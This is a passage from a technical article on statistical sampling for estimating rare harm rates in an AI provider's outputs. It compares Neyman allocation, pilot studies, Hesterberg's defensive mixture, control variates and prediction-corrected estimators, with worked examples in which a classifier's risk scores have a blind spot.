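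The square-root rule explains most of this pattern. The distributions that Dobi and colleagues used imply that an item's true risk rises roughly with the 4.5th power of its score when the score is low. The square root of the risk therefore rises with about the 2.25th power of the score, so an exponent near 2 should work well. An exponent of 4 samples items nearly in proportion to the risk itself, which is no better than random sampling even when the scores are right. The best exponent depends on how a particular classifier's scores relate to risk, so a provider cannot copy it from another system. Dobi and colleagues advise using the smallest exponent that produces enough violating items in the sample.

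The drift test kept the exponent at 1, and its degraded scores widened the intervals by 27% and 63%. Even with the worst of these scores, the interval was about 12% narrower than with no scores. But the test did not include a blind spot. Under the severe drift, only about 0.3% of violating items had scores below 0.05, so hardly any had a very small chance of selection.

The drift test also shows that a common warning sign, Kish's effective sample size, can miss a problem. Pinterest's dashboards report this figure, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. It falls when a few weights dominate, and at exponent 4 it was about 1% of the actual sample. It did not fall during the drift, and rose from 43% of the sample to 49% under the severe drift, because the weights were no more uneven than before. The violating share of the sample did fall, from 1.9%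 to 0.8%, so Pinterest also tracks the number of violating items. Neither figure would help much in the blind-spot case, because reviewers would still find plenty of harm in the high band.

Evidence from real human judgments leads to the same conclusion. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) estimated how often the evidence cited by each of 19 question-answering systems supported its answers. People had already judged all 1,000 answers from each system, so the true rates were known, and an automatic checker had scored every answer. The researchers sorted the answers into ten score bands and compared two ways of dividing 250 labels among them: in proportion to band size, and by Neyman's rule with the standard deviations that the scores implied.

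Neyman's rule reduced the mean squared error for 13 of the 19 systems and increased it for the other six. The changes ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. For the system with the largest gain, the lowest five bands contained no variation, and the rule rightly moved labels elsewhere. For the system with the largest loss, the highest band had scores of almost 1, so the rule cut its labels from 25 to five. But people had accepted only 77% of the answers in that band, and the cut multiplied the band's contribution to the error by about six. This is a milder form of the blind spot at the other end of the scale, because scores close to 1 imply almost no variation, just as scores close to zero do.

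Liu, Zou and colleagues then deliberately changed the scores' confidence in 27 combinations of data and scores, including eight in which people compared pairs of answers. Pushing the probabilities toward 0 and 1 increased the error in 26 combinations. Pulling them toward the middle reduced the error in 20, including one where the scores became less well calibrated. This usually divides the reviews more nearly in proportion to band size, so it can help by limiting how much the scores affect the division, whether or not it makes them more accurate.

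None of these outcomes was rare, and every band got at least two of the 250 labels. When harm rates are well below 1%, scores can be wrong by much larger factors, so the losses can be larger too.

### When a pilot finds no harm

If the provider can't trust the scores, it could instead review a few outputs in each band as a pilot, estimate the standard deviations from the results, and divide the rest of the budget accordingly. But when harms are rare, the pilot may find none in a band that contains some, even if the classifier is good. The estimated standard deviation for that band is then zero, so the band gets no further reviews.

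If a pilot reviews 100 outputs from each band of the original log, there is a 98% chance that none of those from the low band are harmful, and a 61% chance that none from the middle band are. When all the labels in a band are the same, the estimated standard deviation is zero, and Neyman's rule gives that band no further reviews. To have a 95% chance of including at least one harmful output from the low band, the pilot would need about 15,000 reviews there, more than seven times the weekly budget.

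Economists have studied the same problem in experiments, where the two "bands" are a treatment group and a control group, and pilot results are used to decide how many people to put in each. Yamin (2026), in *When and How to Pilot*, proves that the worst-case variance of this method is infinite for a pilot of any finite size. The simplest example is a yes-or-no outcome where everyone in one pilot group has the same result. In simulations based on four published field experiments, the average loss with a 30-person pilot was infinite in six of nine settings.

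A poor estimate of a group's standard deviation can make Neyman allocation worse than an equal split, even if the estimate isn't zero. *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots* (Cai and Rafi, 2022) compares pilot-based allocation with splitting people equally between two groups. With a pilot of 20 and normally distributed outcomes, the equal split is better whenever the larger standard deviation is less than about 1.4 times the smaller. With a more skewed distribution, that limit rises to about 2.2. Neyman allocation can at best halve the variance of an equal split, but a bad pilot can increase it without limit.

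A provider has more to gain from Neyman allocation than these experimenters, because the standard deviations of its score bands can differ by a factor of 28, as in the example. But those standard deviations are much harder to estimate from its labels. Cai and Rafi show that a small pilot does more damage when the outcome has higher kurtosis, a measure of how much the variance depends on rare extreme values. Kurtosis is 3 for a normal distribution and about 1,000 for a harm that occurs in one output in 1,000.

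The simplest repair is to ignore the pilot when it gives an estimate of zero. Cai and Rafi's version of the rule then splits people equally. Choi and colleagues use a pseudo-count, which adds half a case to each side of the tally. If a pilot of m reviews finds X harmful outputs, the estimated harm rate is

(X + ½)/(m + 1).

With no harm found in 100 reviews, the pseudo-count gives an estimated harm rate of 0.5% instead of zero. The low band's estimated standard deviation is then 0.07, five times its true value in the original log, but overestimating it does less harm than underestimating it. If the pilot finds no harm in the low and middle bands and 20 harmful outputs in the high band, the remaining 1,700 reviews are split nearly in proportion to band size, with about 1,578 in the low band, 75 in the middle and 47 in the high. Counting only the second round's precision, the variance is about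 47% of that of a 2,000-review random sample. If the low band's true harm rate is 0.1%, as in the blind-spot case, the variance is about 73% of the random sample's, compared with 23 times the random sample's when the allocation relied on the classifier's near-zero scores. The pseudo-count works because the lowest rate it can give depends on how many outputs people have read. It could give a rate as low as one in 100 million only if the pilot included 50 million reviews and found no harm.

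Yamin proposes a similar rule, which calculates a confidence interval for each group's standard deviation and applies Neyman's formula to the midpoints. A small pilot gives wide intervals and a nearly equal split, and a larger one moves the split toward Neyman allocation. In the simulations, the rule's average loss was never more than 0.09 percentage points above that of an equal split.

*Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead uses results from all groups to estimate each group's variance. It estimates how often a language model solves each problem in a benchmark when it can try many times. A statistical model combines the pilot results from all the problems, so a problem with only successes or only failures still gets a positive estimated variance, and every problem gets at least one new attempt. Compared with giving every problem the same number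 of attempts, this reduced the variance by 12.8% on average with eight attempts per problem and by 33.6% with 64. Knowing the success rates exactly would have reduced it by about 60%. The method suits a benchmark with dozens of similar problems better than a log with three very different score bands, where the high band's results provide little information about the low band.

A pilot also complicates the final estimate. If a band's pilot results determine how many more reviews it gets, they also determine how much the pilot counts in the band's average, so pooling all the labels can introduce bias. Choi and colleagues avoid this by counting the pilot outputs as labeled and using only the second round of reviews to estimate the rest of the band, but the pilot then adds almost nothing to the precision when the band is large. Shen and colleagues fix the pilot's weight before the pilot starts,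 which keeps the estimate unbiased and uses both rounds.

The evidence from the 19 question-answering systems makes it doubtful that a pilot is worth this trouble. Liu, Zou and colleagues used a fifth of the labels for a pilot, spread across the bands in proportion to their size, and pooled all the labels at the end. Allocating the remaining labels by the pilot's results gave a larger error for all 19 systems than allocating them by the automatic scores. Averaging the two allocations did better than using the scores alone for 17 systems, but in only one of the eight sets of paired comparisons.

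The pilot's labels were useful even when their results weren't used to allocate the remaining labels. Allocating the whole budget by the scores alone increased the error for six of the 19 systems, by up to 72%. When a fifth of the labels were spread by band size and only the remainder was allocated by the scores, the error increased for two systems, by at most 25%, and the largest improvement was still about 50%. The defensive mixture is based on this idea of reserving part of the budget.

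## What does a defensive mixture guarantee?

Tim Hesterberg developed the defensive mixture in the 1980s, while simulating how often a large electric utility might run out of oil. People considered importance sampling risky for such problems because they couldn't be sure that the chosen design covered every way a shortage might happen. Hesterberg proposed drawing part of the sample from the original distribution and the rest from the chosen design.

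For a provider, the original distribution is the uniform one, which gives each of the N outputs a probability of 1/N. Let gᵢ be the probability that a design based on risk scores gives output i. The mixture draws output i with probability

pᵢ = λ/N + (1 − λ)gᵢ

where λ is the uniform share. Every label in a uniform random sample has a weight of 1. On the same scale, a label from the mixture has the weight

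1/(N pᵢ) = 1/(λ + (1 − λ)N gᵢ).

Since gᵢ cannot be negative, the weight is never more than 1/λ. If λ is 0.2, every output keeps at least a fifth of the chance of review it would have in a random sample, so no weight exceeds 5.

With 2,000 reviews, one harmful output can then raise the estimate by at most 5/2,000, or 0.25 percentage points. In the earlier design that drew outputs in proportion to the square root of their scores, a harmful output with a score of one in 100 million would have added more than nine percentage points.

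### From the weights to the variance

The limit on the weights leads directly to a limit on the variance. For the Hansen–Hurwitz estimator, the variance is

(1/n) [ (1/N²) Σ yᵢ/pᵢ − H² ].

Because 1/(N pᵢ) is at most 1/λ, the first term in the brackets is at most (1/λ) × (1/N) Σ yᵢ, which is H/λ. Therefore

variance ≤ (1/n)(H/λ − H²) = [H(1 − H) + (1 − λ)H²]/(λn).

*Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling* (He and Owen, 2014) gives the same bound, (σ² + (1 − λ)μ²)/λ per draw, for any quantity with mean μ and variance σ². It credits the bound to Hesterberg's 1988 dissertation.

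The part H(1 − H)/(λn) is the variance of an estimate from a uniform random sample of λn reviews. So, apart from the H² term, the mixture is never worse than its uniform part used alone. With 2,000 reviews and λ = 0.2, a provider's estimate is always at least about as accurate as one from the 400 uniform reviews without the 1,600 score-based ones.

The H² term is negligible when harm is rare. At a harm rate of 0.1415%, it raises the limit from 5 times a random sample's variance to 5.006 times. The term matters more for common outcomes. If every output were harmful, a uniform random sample would always give 100%, but the plain weighted estimate would still vary because the sum of the weights changes from sample to sample.

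Two other estimators remove the extra term. One is Hájek's variant, which Hesterberg calls the ratio estimate. The other is Hesterberg's regression estimate. The weights average exactly 1 over all possible draws, and the regression estimate corrects for samples in which they don't. In large samples, the variance of either estimator is at most 1/λ times that of simple random sampling.

Score bands give the cleanest version of the guarantee. If Neyman's rule would give band k a share aₖ of the reviews, the defensive version gives it

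nₖ = λnWₖ + (1 − λ)naₖ.

Each band therefore gets at least λ times the reviews it would get in proportion to its size. Putting that minimum into the variance formula gives

Σ Wₖ²Sₖ²/nₖ ≤ (1/λ) × Σ WₖSₖ²/n.

The sum on the right is the variance when the provider allocates all n reviews in proportion to band size. This variance is never more than that of a random sample of n outputs. The limit of 1/λ holds here for any sample size and without the H² term, apart from rounding to whole reviews.

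The same formula also gives each band at least 1 − λ times the reviews that the scores alone would give it, so the variance is at most 1/(1 − λ) times that of the score-based division. With λ = 0.2, adding the uniform part raises the variance by at most 25%, and the resulting variance is at most five times that of a random sample.

No design that samples according to the scores is guaranteed to match random sampling in every case. Zhou (2025) proves this for the ratio estimate in large samples in *From Minimax Optimal Importance Sampling to Uniformly Ergodic Importance-tempered MCMC*. Sampling from the original distribution gives the lowest worst-case variance unless a single item makes up more than half of that distribution, which no single output in a log does.

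### A fifth of the reviews in the example

The table applies λ = 0.2 to the log of a million outputs. The "correct scores" rows use the original log, which has a harm rate of 0.1415%. In the "blind spot" rows, the low band's true harm rate is 0.1%, but its scores imply a rate of one in 100 million.

| Case | Division of 2,000 reviews | Low | Middle | High | Variance as a multiple of a random sample's |
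|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct scores | Neyman allocation | 1,444 | 341 | 215 | 0.245 |
| Correct scores | Defensive mixture | 1,535 | 291 | 174 | 0.248 |
| Blind spot | Neyman allocation | 36 | 1,205 | 759 | 23 |
| Blind spot | Defensive mixture | 409 | 982 | 609 | 2.05 |

With correct scores, the mixture raises the variance by only 1.2%. Neyman's rule already assigns most reviews to the low band, so the uniform part moves just 91 more reviews there, and small departures from the best allocation increase the variance only slightly.

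In the blind-spot case, the mixture cuts the variance from 23 times a random sample's to 2.05 times. This is well below the limit of 5 because much of the harm is still where the scores predict it. The low band contributes 44% of a random sample's variance. The mixture multiplies that contribution by 4.6, since the band gets 409 reviews instead of 1,900, but it removes nearly all of the variance from the other two bands. The mixture's total variance approaches 5 times a random sample's only when almost all the harm is in outputs that the scores rate as safe.

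A limit on variance does not ensure that reviewers find the new harm. With 409 reviews in the low band, where one output in 1,000 is harmful, they find no harmful outputs there in about 66% of weeks. In those weeks the estimate is again about 0.12%, although the true rate is 0.2175%. When they find one, the estimate rises by 0.23 percentage points to about 0.35%, which is too high but of the right order of magnitude. Under Neyman allocation, a single find raised the estimate to about 2.8%.

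The uniform part shortens the time the provider needs to find a harmful case. If the harm continues at the same rate, the provider needs eight weeks for a 95% chance of finding at least one case in the low band. With only 36 reviews a week in that band, it would need more than a year and a half. A random sample has an 85% chance of finding one in the first week.

### Why each draw is weighted by the whole mixture

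The weight of a harmful output found in the uniform part of the sample should reflect the sum of its chances of selection from the uniform and score-based parts. A weight of 1, as in any random sample, would ignore the chance of selecting the same output through the score-based part.

Suppose the provider in the blind-spot case weighted each draw only by the part of the mixture that produced it. A harmful output from the low band would add 0.05 points to the estimate if the uniform part had selected it, and 2.6 points if the score-based part had. The estimate would still be correct on average, but the 29 score-based reviews in the low band would keep their large weights, making the variance about 19 times that of a random sample. When the provider weights by the whole mixture instead, every harmful output in the band adds 0.23 points, and the variance is 2.05 times that of a random sample.

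The general reason, which Owen (2018) gives in *Monte Carlo*, is that 1/x is convex. The reciprocal of an average is never more than the average of the reciprocals, so dividing by the mixture's average probability can't give a higher variance than dividing by each part's own probability. Computer graphics researchers call this weighting the balance heuristic and use it to combine different ways of tracing light between a lamp and a camera.

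The provider therefore has to record the score of every output it reviews, including those it selected uniformly. It should also fix the size of the uniform part at exactly λn reviews instead of choosing the source of each draw at random. He and Owen show that fixing the numbers can reduce the variance but never increase it. In Hesterberg's oil simulation, fixing them made the plain estimate of one cost four times as efficient but barely changed the regression estimate.

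### One sample for many kinds of harm

A provider usually wants separate rates for several kinds of harm, such as fraud, self-harm and privacy violations. The limit on the weights depends only on how the provider selects outputs, so it applies to every label that reviewers record. If reviewers check each output against ten policies, the variance of each of the ten estimates is at most 1/λ times that of a random-sample estimate for the same policy, plus the small H² term if the provider uses the plain estimate.

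This protects estimates for policies that the classifier was not built for. Suppose that reviewers in the blind-spot case also record privacy violations, which occur at the same rate in all three bands. Under Neyman allocation for the original harm, the variance of the estimated privacy violation rate would be 50 times what a random sample would give. With the mixture, it would be 4.4 times, close to the limit of 5.

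Hesterberg's oil simulation shows the same benefit. The utility had to choose how much oil to hold at the start of winter. Hesterberg designed the sampling to estimate the cost of shortages, which happened in about 0.3% of simulated winters. His most elaborate design drew half the winters from the original distribution and half from seven others, each for a different combination of months that could cause a shortage. The regression estimate of the shortage cost was about 238 times as efficient as under simple random sampling. For five other quantities, such as the oil left in December, it was 0.84 to 2.89 times as efficient. Hesterberg reports that without the mixture, the regression estimate for such quantities would have been about 20 times worse than simple random sampling, and the plain weighted estimate 3,000 times worse.

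The simulation also shows that the H² term, or μ² in the general formula, becomes important when the squared mean is much larger than the variance. Half the sample came from the original distribution, so without that term the variance would be at most about twice that of simple sampling. The plain estimate of the December oil stock had about 14 times the variance of simple sampling, because that stock is usually large and fairly steady. For a rare harm, the squared mean is much smaller than the variance, so the term adds little.

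### How large the uniform share should be

Hesterberg tested different shares on a problem with a known answer. A variable follows the standard normal distribution, a bell curve centered on 0, and exceeds 2.326 with 1% probability. The score-based design corresponds to a bell curve centered on 2.326, which makes large values common. In each of 2,000 experiments, he drew 40 values and used them to estimate the 1% probability and the variable's mean. The table gives mean squared errors as multiples of those under simple random sampling.

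| Share from the original distribution | 1% probability, plain estimate | 1% probability, ratio estimate | Mean, plain estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.027 | 1.67 | about 660 |
| 0.1 | 0.030 | 0.097 | 3.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.053 | 0.065 | 1.2 |

For the rare event, the plain estimate works best with no mixture, though a mixture share of 0.1 makes it only slightly worse. With that share, the ratio estimate is about ten times better than simple sampling, but without the mixture it is worse than simple sampling. The design was not meant to measure the mean, and its estimate of the mean is useless without the mixture but tolerable with it.

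The figure of 660 is too low, as Hesterberg calculates that the true factor is 1,433. The largest weights are so rare that 2,000 experiments did not include enough of them to show how bad the design was. This is a good reason to limit the weights in advance instead of waiting for a problem to appear in the data.

He generally uses a λ between 0.1 and 0.5. Larger values suit problems where the design may be poor, where one sample has to estimate many quantities, or where the analyst uses the ratio estimate. Smaller values suit estimating a single small probability accurately. He found that the results don't depend much on λ as long as it is not near zero. He suggests that a trial study could help choose the value.

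The provider's example agrees with this advice:

| Uniform share (λ) | Worst-case variance, as a multiple of a random sample's | Extra variance with correct scores, compared with Neyman allocation | Variance in the blind-spot case, as a multiple of a random sample's | Chance of finding no harm in the low band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | 200,000 | almost none | 23 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.1% | 6.4 | 88% |
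| 0.1 | 10 | 0.3% | 3.7 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 5 | 1.2% | 2.05 | 66% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 10% | 0.88 | 38% |

Even a uniform share of 0.05 removes most of the damage from bad scores, and it barely increases the variance if the scores are good. The increase is small partly because the low band is large and needs many reviews anyway. If a classifier concentrated nearly all the harm in a small high band, more of the uniform reviews would be wasted, and the variance would grow by a factor closer to the limit of 1/(1 − λ).

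The first row represents a token floor, a constant that keeps every probability above zero but is too small to change the design much. The ε of one in a million in the Pinterest simulation by Dobi and colleagues is an example. Adding it to every score produces a mixture of sampling by views times score and sampling by views alone, where sampling by views alone plays the part of the uniform design. Its share is

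λ = ε/(ε + average score).

The simulated scores average about 0.2, so λ is about 0.000005 and weights could reach about 200,000. Across 20 samples of 10,000 items each, the protective part of the mixture would supply about one item. A λ of 0.2 would need an ε of about 0.05.

Dobi and colleagues include the floor for a different reason, to keep the estimate unbiased when new content has no score yet. A provider whose sampling formula has a positive constant should still calculate λ before assuming that the formula limits the variance.

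### Keeping the benefit of very good scores

The limit of 1/λ is relative to random sampling. Owen points out that no such limit exists relative to the score-based design when the provider uses the plain estimate with independent draws. If the score-based design already has a very small variance, adding a uniform part can increase it greatly.

Suppose the scores were perfect, so that the provider could use the zero-variance design and draw only from the 1,415 harmful outputs in the original log. If it instead used a mixture with λ = 0.2 and picked the part for each draw at random, about a fifth of the draws would land on harmless outputs. The number would vary by chance, giving the estimate a standard error of about 1% of the harm rate. The estimate would still be very precise, but in relative terms its standard error would be infinitely larger than that of the zero-variance design, which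 is zero.

Art Owen and Yi Zhou solved this problem in 2000 with control variates. A control variate is a quantity whose true average the analyst already knows. The analyst uses the difference between its sample average and its true average to correct the estimate. Owen and Zhou used the ratio gᵢ/pᵢ, which is an output's probability under the score-based design divided by its probability under the mixture. This ratio averages exactly 1 over all possible draws from the mixture.

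In the example with perfect scores, gᵢ/pᵢ is about 1.25 for every harmful output and zero for every harmless one. If a sample happens to contain too many harmful outputs, the average ratio exceeds 1 by the same proportion as the estimate exceeds the true rate, so the correction recovers the true rate exactly.

For a mixture of several designs, where design j gets a share αⱼ of the draws and has variance σⱼ² per draw, the variance with the best correction is at most

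(1/n) × the smallest value of σⱼ²/αⱼ.

The mixture is then never worse than any one of its parts used alone, even if the provider doesn't know which part is best. With just a uniform part and one score-based part, the method amounts to Hesterberg's regression estimate.

A provider that uses score bands gets both limits from the formula for nₖ, without control variates. It fixes the number of reviews in each band, so the average of gᵢ/pᵢ is exactly 1 in every sample and needs no correction. For rare harms, Hesterberg also found that the regression estimate is only slightly better than the plain one. The correction is more useful when a provider draws outputs individually or combines several designs, such as one for each kind of harm.

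Equal shares can waste draws when there are many designs. If only one of 20 designs is useful for a particular harm, that design gets just 5% of the draws. He and Owen show that the variance is a convex function of the shares, so a search for the best shares can't get stuck at a false minimum. This remains true when the search also optimizes the control variates' coefficients. A provider could use a pilot sample to estimate the best shares for one harm, or for a weighted combination of several. *Combining Control Variates and Likelihood Ratios for Variance Reduction in Simulation* (2026) notes that relatively little research has optimized the sampling design and the control variates together.

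Optimized shares can end up near zero, which would remove the protection. He and Owen recommend setting a minimum share for each design and prove that this adds little variance. With five designs, 2,000 draws and at least ten draws from each, the variance is at most about 2% above that of the best unrestricted shares. However, ten uniform reviews out of 2,000 would guarantee only that the variance is at most 200 times that of a random sample, so a provider worried about blind spots needs a much higher minimum for the uniform part.

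### Discarding large weights instead

Another way to limit the weights is to ignore observations whose weights exceed a threshold, by setting those weights to zero. Yu, Lu and Li (2018) do this in *A weight-bounded importance sampling method for variance reduction*, sampling only from the chosen design. They choose the highest threshold at which the average weights in groups of observations still pass a test for a normal distribution. They report that this method substantially outperforms the defensive mixture.

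Their first test is a five-dimensional integral for which ordinary importance sampling has infinite variance. With 10,000 draws, their method's mean squared error was between 190 and 690 times lower than that of a defensive mixture with λ = 0.1. Their second test estimates the chance that a portfolio of 1,000 loans suffers a large loss, which is 3.5 in a million:

| Method | Typical error (per million) |
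|---|---|
| Importance sampling alone | 3.2 |
| Defensive mixture, λ = 0.1 | 6.2 |
| Defensive mixture, λ = 0.5 | 6.8 |
| Large weights set to zero | 2.9 to 3.3 |

In the loan problem, the original design was already good, so the draws that the mixture used for protection were unnecessary. Discarding large weights was barely better than making no change.

Yu and colleagues state that their method assumes the region with large weights contributes little to the total. This holds in both tests but not in a blind spot. When outputs in the blind-spot case are divided by score, every label from the low band has a weight of about 53, and labels from the other bands have weights below 0.1. If the threshold were 50, the provider would discard every harmful output that reviewers found in the low band, and its estimate would stay near 0.12% however much the new harm grew.

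In a single week, that estimate would have less than half the mean squared error of the defensive mixture, because always being 0.095 points too low is a smaller error than the mixture's standard error of 0.149 points. But averaging several weeks reduces the random error and leaves the bias unchanged. After three weeks the mixture's average is the more accurate of the two, and its advantage grows as more weeks are added.

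Orenstein (2018), in *Robust Importance Sampling with Adaptive Winsorization*, proposes reducing extreme values to a threshold instead of discarding them. The method chooses the threshold by roughly balancing the added bias against the reduction in variance. Like discarding, it introduces some bias, so a provider that wants to detect unexpected harms should be cautious about using it in place of uniform reviews.

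### Use in database searches

*Approximate Selection with Guarantees using Proxies* (Kang, Gan and colleagues, 2020) describes SUPG, a system that uses a defensive mixture to find rare items in large datasets, such as the video frames that contain a hummingbird. A model that takes little compute scores every item, and people or a more compute-intensive model label a limited number of them. SUPG uses those labels to choose a score threshold, so that the items above it include, for example, at least 90% of the frames with hummingbirds.

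SUPG selects items for labeling with the same design as in the provider's example, with 90% of the probability on sampling in proportion to the square root of the score and 10% on uniform sampling. Good scores make the search more efficient, but the guarantee doesn't require calibrated scores. It relies on a large-sample approximation, which Kang and colleagues found adequate for samples of more than 100.

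In tests on simulated data, SUPG worked well with every uniform share tried from 0.1 to 0.5, which matches Hesterberg's advice. The SUPG paper also reports that some uniform sampling is necessary to avoid catastrophic failures. In another test, random noise was added to the scores and any negative result was set to zero. Most of the original scores were close to zero, so many items ended up with a score of exactly zero, and only the uniform part could select them. SUPG still did better than uniform sampling at every noise level. But random noise spreads errors over all kinds of items, so the test is little evidence of how SUPG performs when a classifier misses one whole kind of harm.

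Later systems still use the mixture. *Streaming Model Cascades for Semantic SQL* (Liskowski, 2026) describes SUPG-IT, a version for the data company Snowflake in which language models answer questions about each row of a database table. SUPG needs a score for every row before it can start sampling, but SUPG-IT applies the mixture separately to each batch of rows as it arrives. The mixture includes uniform sampling in case the cheap model gives low scores to a whole group of rows that should match.

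SUPG-IT also keeps sampling rows that its current thresholds would accept or reject automatically. If it labeled only the uncertain rows in between, it would save effort but could never correct a bad early threshold, because it would stop collecting labels from the rows it was getting wrong.

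## Can the mixture be tuned never to lose to random sampling?

A defensive mixture with a fixed uniform share λ can have up to 1/λ times the variance of a random sample. The actual ratio depends on how well λ suits the scores. In the blind-spot case, where the classifier rates as safe almost all of a low band with 950 harmful outputs, a share of 0.2 gives 2.05 times the variance of a random sample. A share of 0.89 would reduce the ratio to 0.57, almost exactly what Neyman allocation achieves with correct scores. But in the original log, where the scores are right, a share of 0.89 would give a ratio of 0.43 instead of 0.25.

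A provider that knew how wrong its scores were could therefore choose the best share each week and never do worse than random sampling. Several recent methods try to estimate that share from labels. Most of them also use the classifier to predict labels for the outputs that nobody reviews.

### Predicting every label and correcting the predictions

Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, start with a predicted label fᵢ for every output, such as its risk score, and use the reviews to measure how far off the predictions are:

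Ĥ = (1/N) [Σ fᵢ + Σ (yᵢ − fᵢ)/πᵢ]

The first sum covers the whole log and the second covers only the reviewed outputs. If the scores are too high, the first sum overstates the harm and the second subtracts the excess on average. The estimate is therefore unbiased however bad the predictions are. With uniform sampling, this method is called prediction-powered inference. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that survey statisticians already knew it as the difference estimator.

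If the provider decides on each output independently, the variance for a fixed log is

variance = (1/N²) Σ (yᵢ − fᵢ)² (1/πᵢ − 1).

Zrnic and Candès treat the log as a sample from a larger population, so they add a term for its randomness. This term is negligible for a million outputs and 2,000 reviews.

The prediction's error now takes the place of the label, so the ideal πᵢ is proportional to the typical size of that error, √E[(yᵢ − fᵢ)²]. For a calibrated score r used as the prediction, this is √(r(1 − r)). An output with a score of 0.99 gets only a fifth of the sampling probability of one with a score of 0.5, because the classifier is almost certainly right about it. Under the plain weighted estimate, where the ideal πᵢ is proportional to √r, it would get 1.4 times the probability of the 0.5 output. For low scores, √(r(1 − r)) is nearly equal to √r, so the two designs barely differ for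 most of the log.

Score bands already provide much of this benefit. If every output in a band has the same prediction, the prediction cancels out of the band's estimate and leaves the ordinary average of the labels. In the original log, uniform sampling with the bands' harm rates as predictions gives 86% of a random sample's variance, the same as allocating reviews in proportion to band size. The ideal design gives 25%, the same as Neyman allocation. Predictions improve on the bands only if they distinguish between outputs within a band.

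The predictions should also be probabilities. For yes-or-no labels, Zrnic and Candès use the more likely label as the prediction. In the example, that would make every prediction zero, because no band has a harm rate above 50%, and the formula would reduce to the Horvitz–Thompson estimate.

Predictions do not help when the classifier gives a harmful output a prediction near zero. The error is then nearly 1, so finding that output in review changes the estimate about as much as it would without predictions. Zrnic and Candès therefore mix in uniform sampling. They tune its share on past labels if there are any, and set it to 0.5 in their sequential experiments.

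The limit on the variance also holds for this estimator. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), a study of language models that label online comments, proves a version of this limit for designs that sample every item with at least δ times its probability under uniform sampling. When reviewers read a small part of the data, the variance is at most about 1/δ times that of uniform sampling with the same predictions, whatever model makes them.

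### Paths from score-based to uniform sampling

Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, replace the fixed share with one that depends on the quality of the scores. They define a budget-preserving path, a continuous series of designs with the same expected number of reviews. A number ρ gives the position on the path, from the score-based design π at ρ = 0 to the uniform design at ρ = 1. Two of their examples are

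linear: (1 − ρ)π + ρ × (uniform probability)

geometric: proportional to π^(1 − ρ)

The linear path consists of defensive mixtures, where ρ is the share of uniform sampling. The geometric path shrinks the ratios between sampling probabilities as ρ increases. If one output is 100 times as likely to be reviewed as another at ρ = 0, it is ten times as likely at ρ = 0.5.

The method has three steps:

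1. Use past labels, or a first batch called the burn-in, to fit a function ê² that predicts each output's squared error.
2. Try values of ρ between 0 and 1, and choose the one with the lowest average of ê²/π^(ρ), the only part of the variance that depends on the design.
3. Sample with the chosen probabilities and calculate the prediction-corrected estimate.

By the paper's main theorem, if the chosen ρ approaches the true best value as the data grow, the resulting variance is no higher than at either end of the path. This is because both ends are among the candidates. On both paths the variance is a convex function of ρ, so it has a single minimum unless π is already uniform. If that minimum lies strictly between the ends, the tuned design has lower variance than either end.

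On the linear path, some reliance on the scores helps whenever outputs with larger squared errors tend to have higher sampling probabilities. This is a weak requirement. Even the blind-spot case meets it, because the scores are still accurate for the middle and high bands, so the best share in that case is 0.89 instead of 1.

Li and colleagues recommend the geometric path, which did better than the linear one on their election data. It can also correct a design that follows the scores too closely. For yes-or-no labels, they often start from probabilities proportional to min(r, 1 − r), which is the risk itself rather than its square root when scores are below 0.5. In the original log, this starting design has 16% more variance than uniform sampling with the same predictions, even though the scores are perfectly calibrated. Halfway along the geometric path, the probabilities are proportional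 to √r and the variance is within 1% of the ideal. At the best point on the linear path, the variance is still about 16% above the ideal.

However, on the geometric path with any ρ below 1, an output's sampling probability still approaches zero as its score does, so the 1/λ limit does not apply. In the blind-spot case, the geometric design at ρ = 0.2 gives the low band 143 reviews, and its variance is 5.8 times that of a random sample, compared with 2.05 times for the linear design at the same ρ.

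### Allowing for errors in the error estimate

Choosing ρ to minimize estimated variance fails if the same estimate also determines the sampling probabilities. Li and colleagues prove that if π is proportional to ê, the calculation always returns ρ = 0. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no other design has a lower estimated variance, so the calculation favors sampling by ê alone even when ê is inaccurate.

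Their solution is to assume that the squared errors might differ from ê² by amounts εᵢ, and to choose the ρ whose worst case is best:

minimize over ρ the maximum over ε of (1/N) Σ (êᵢ² + εᵢ)/πᵢ^(ρ).

By default, √(Σ εᵢ²) can be at most a constant c. The worst allowed ε adds c√(Σ 1/πᵢ²) to the sum. This term penalizes small sampling probabilities and is lowest for the uniform design, so a large c pushes the design toward uniform sampling. Setting c = 0 gives the original method. Li and colleagues choose c by cross-validation, testing candidate values on labels held out from the fit.

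### Results on surveys and text

Li and colleagues tested the method on a 2020 post-election survey by the Pew Research Center, estimating the share of people who approved of Joe Biden's political messaging. A neural network predicted each person's answer, and the burn-in labels counted toward the budget. Over 500 trials, they measured effective sample size, here the number of labels that uniform sampling with the same predictions would need for equal precision. Score-based sampling did clearly worse than uniform sampling when the burn-in was small, but overtook it as the burn-in grew. The minimax version did at least as well as both at every burn-in size, and its ρ fell as the error estimates improved.

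The same pattern appeared in Californian census data, where the target was the relationship between age and income. Three further tests used labels and stated confidence from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The targets were the share of news articles that lean right, the effect of hedging on whether a request seems polite, and the share of headlines that contain misinformation. GPT-4o was often overconfident, so sampling by its confidence often gave wide intervals. The minimax version was essentially never worse than either alternative, and in some cases was much better than both.

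A small simulation shows the size of the effect. The error estimate was half the true average in one region and a quarter too high elsewhere:

| Design, with a budget of 1,400 labels | Effective sample size |
|---|---|
| Uniform | 1,400 |
| Score-based | 1,213 |
| Minimax, one c for all the data | 1,491 |
| Minimax, allowing errors only in the underestimated region | 1,495 |

Tuning turned a loss of 13% into a gain of about 7%. However, a twofold underestimate is mild compared with the blind-spot case, where the scores understate the typical error in the low band by a factor of about 300.

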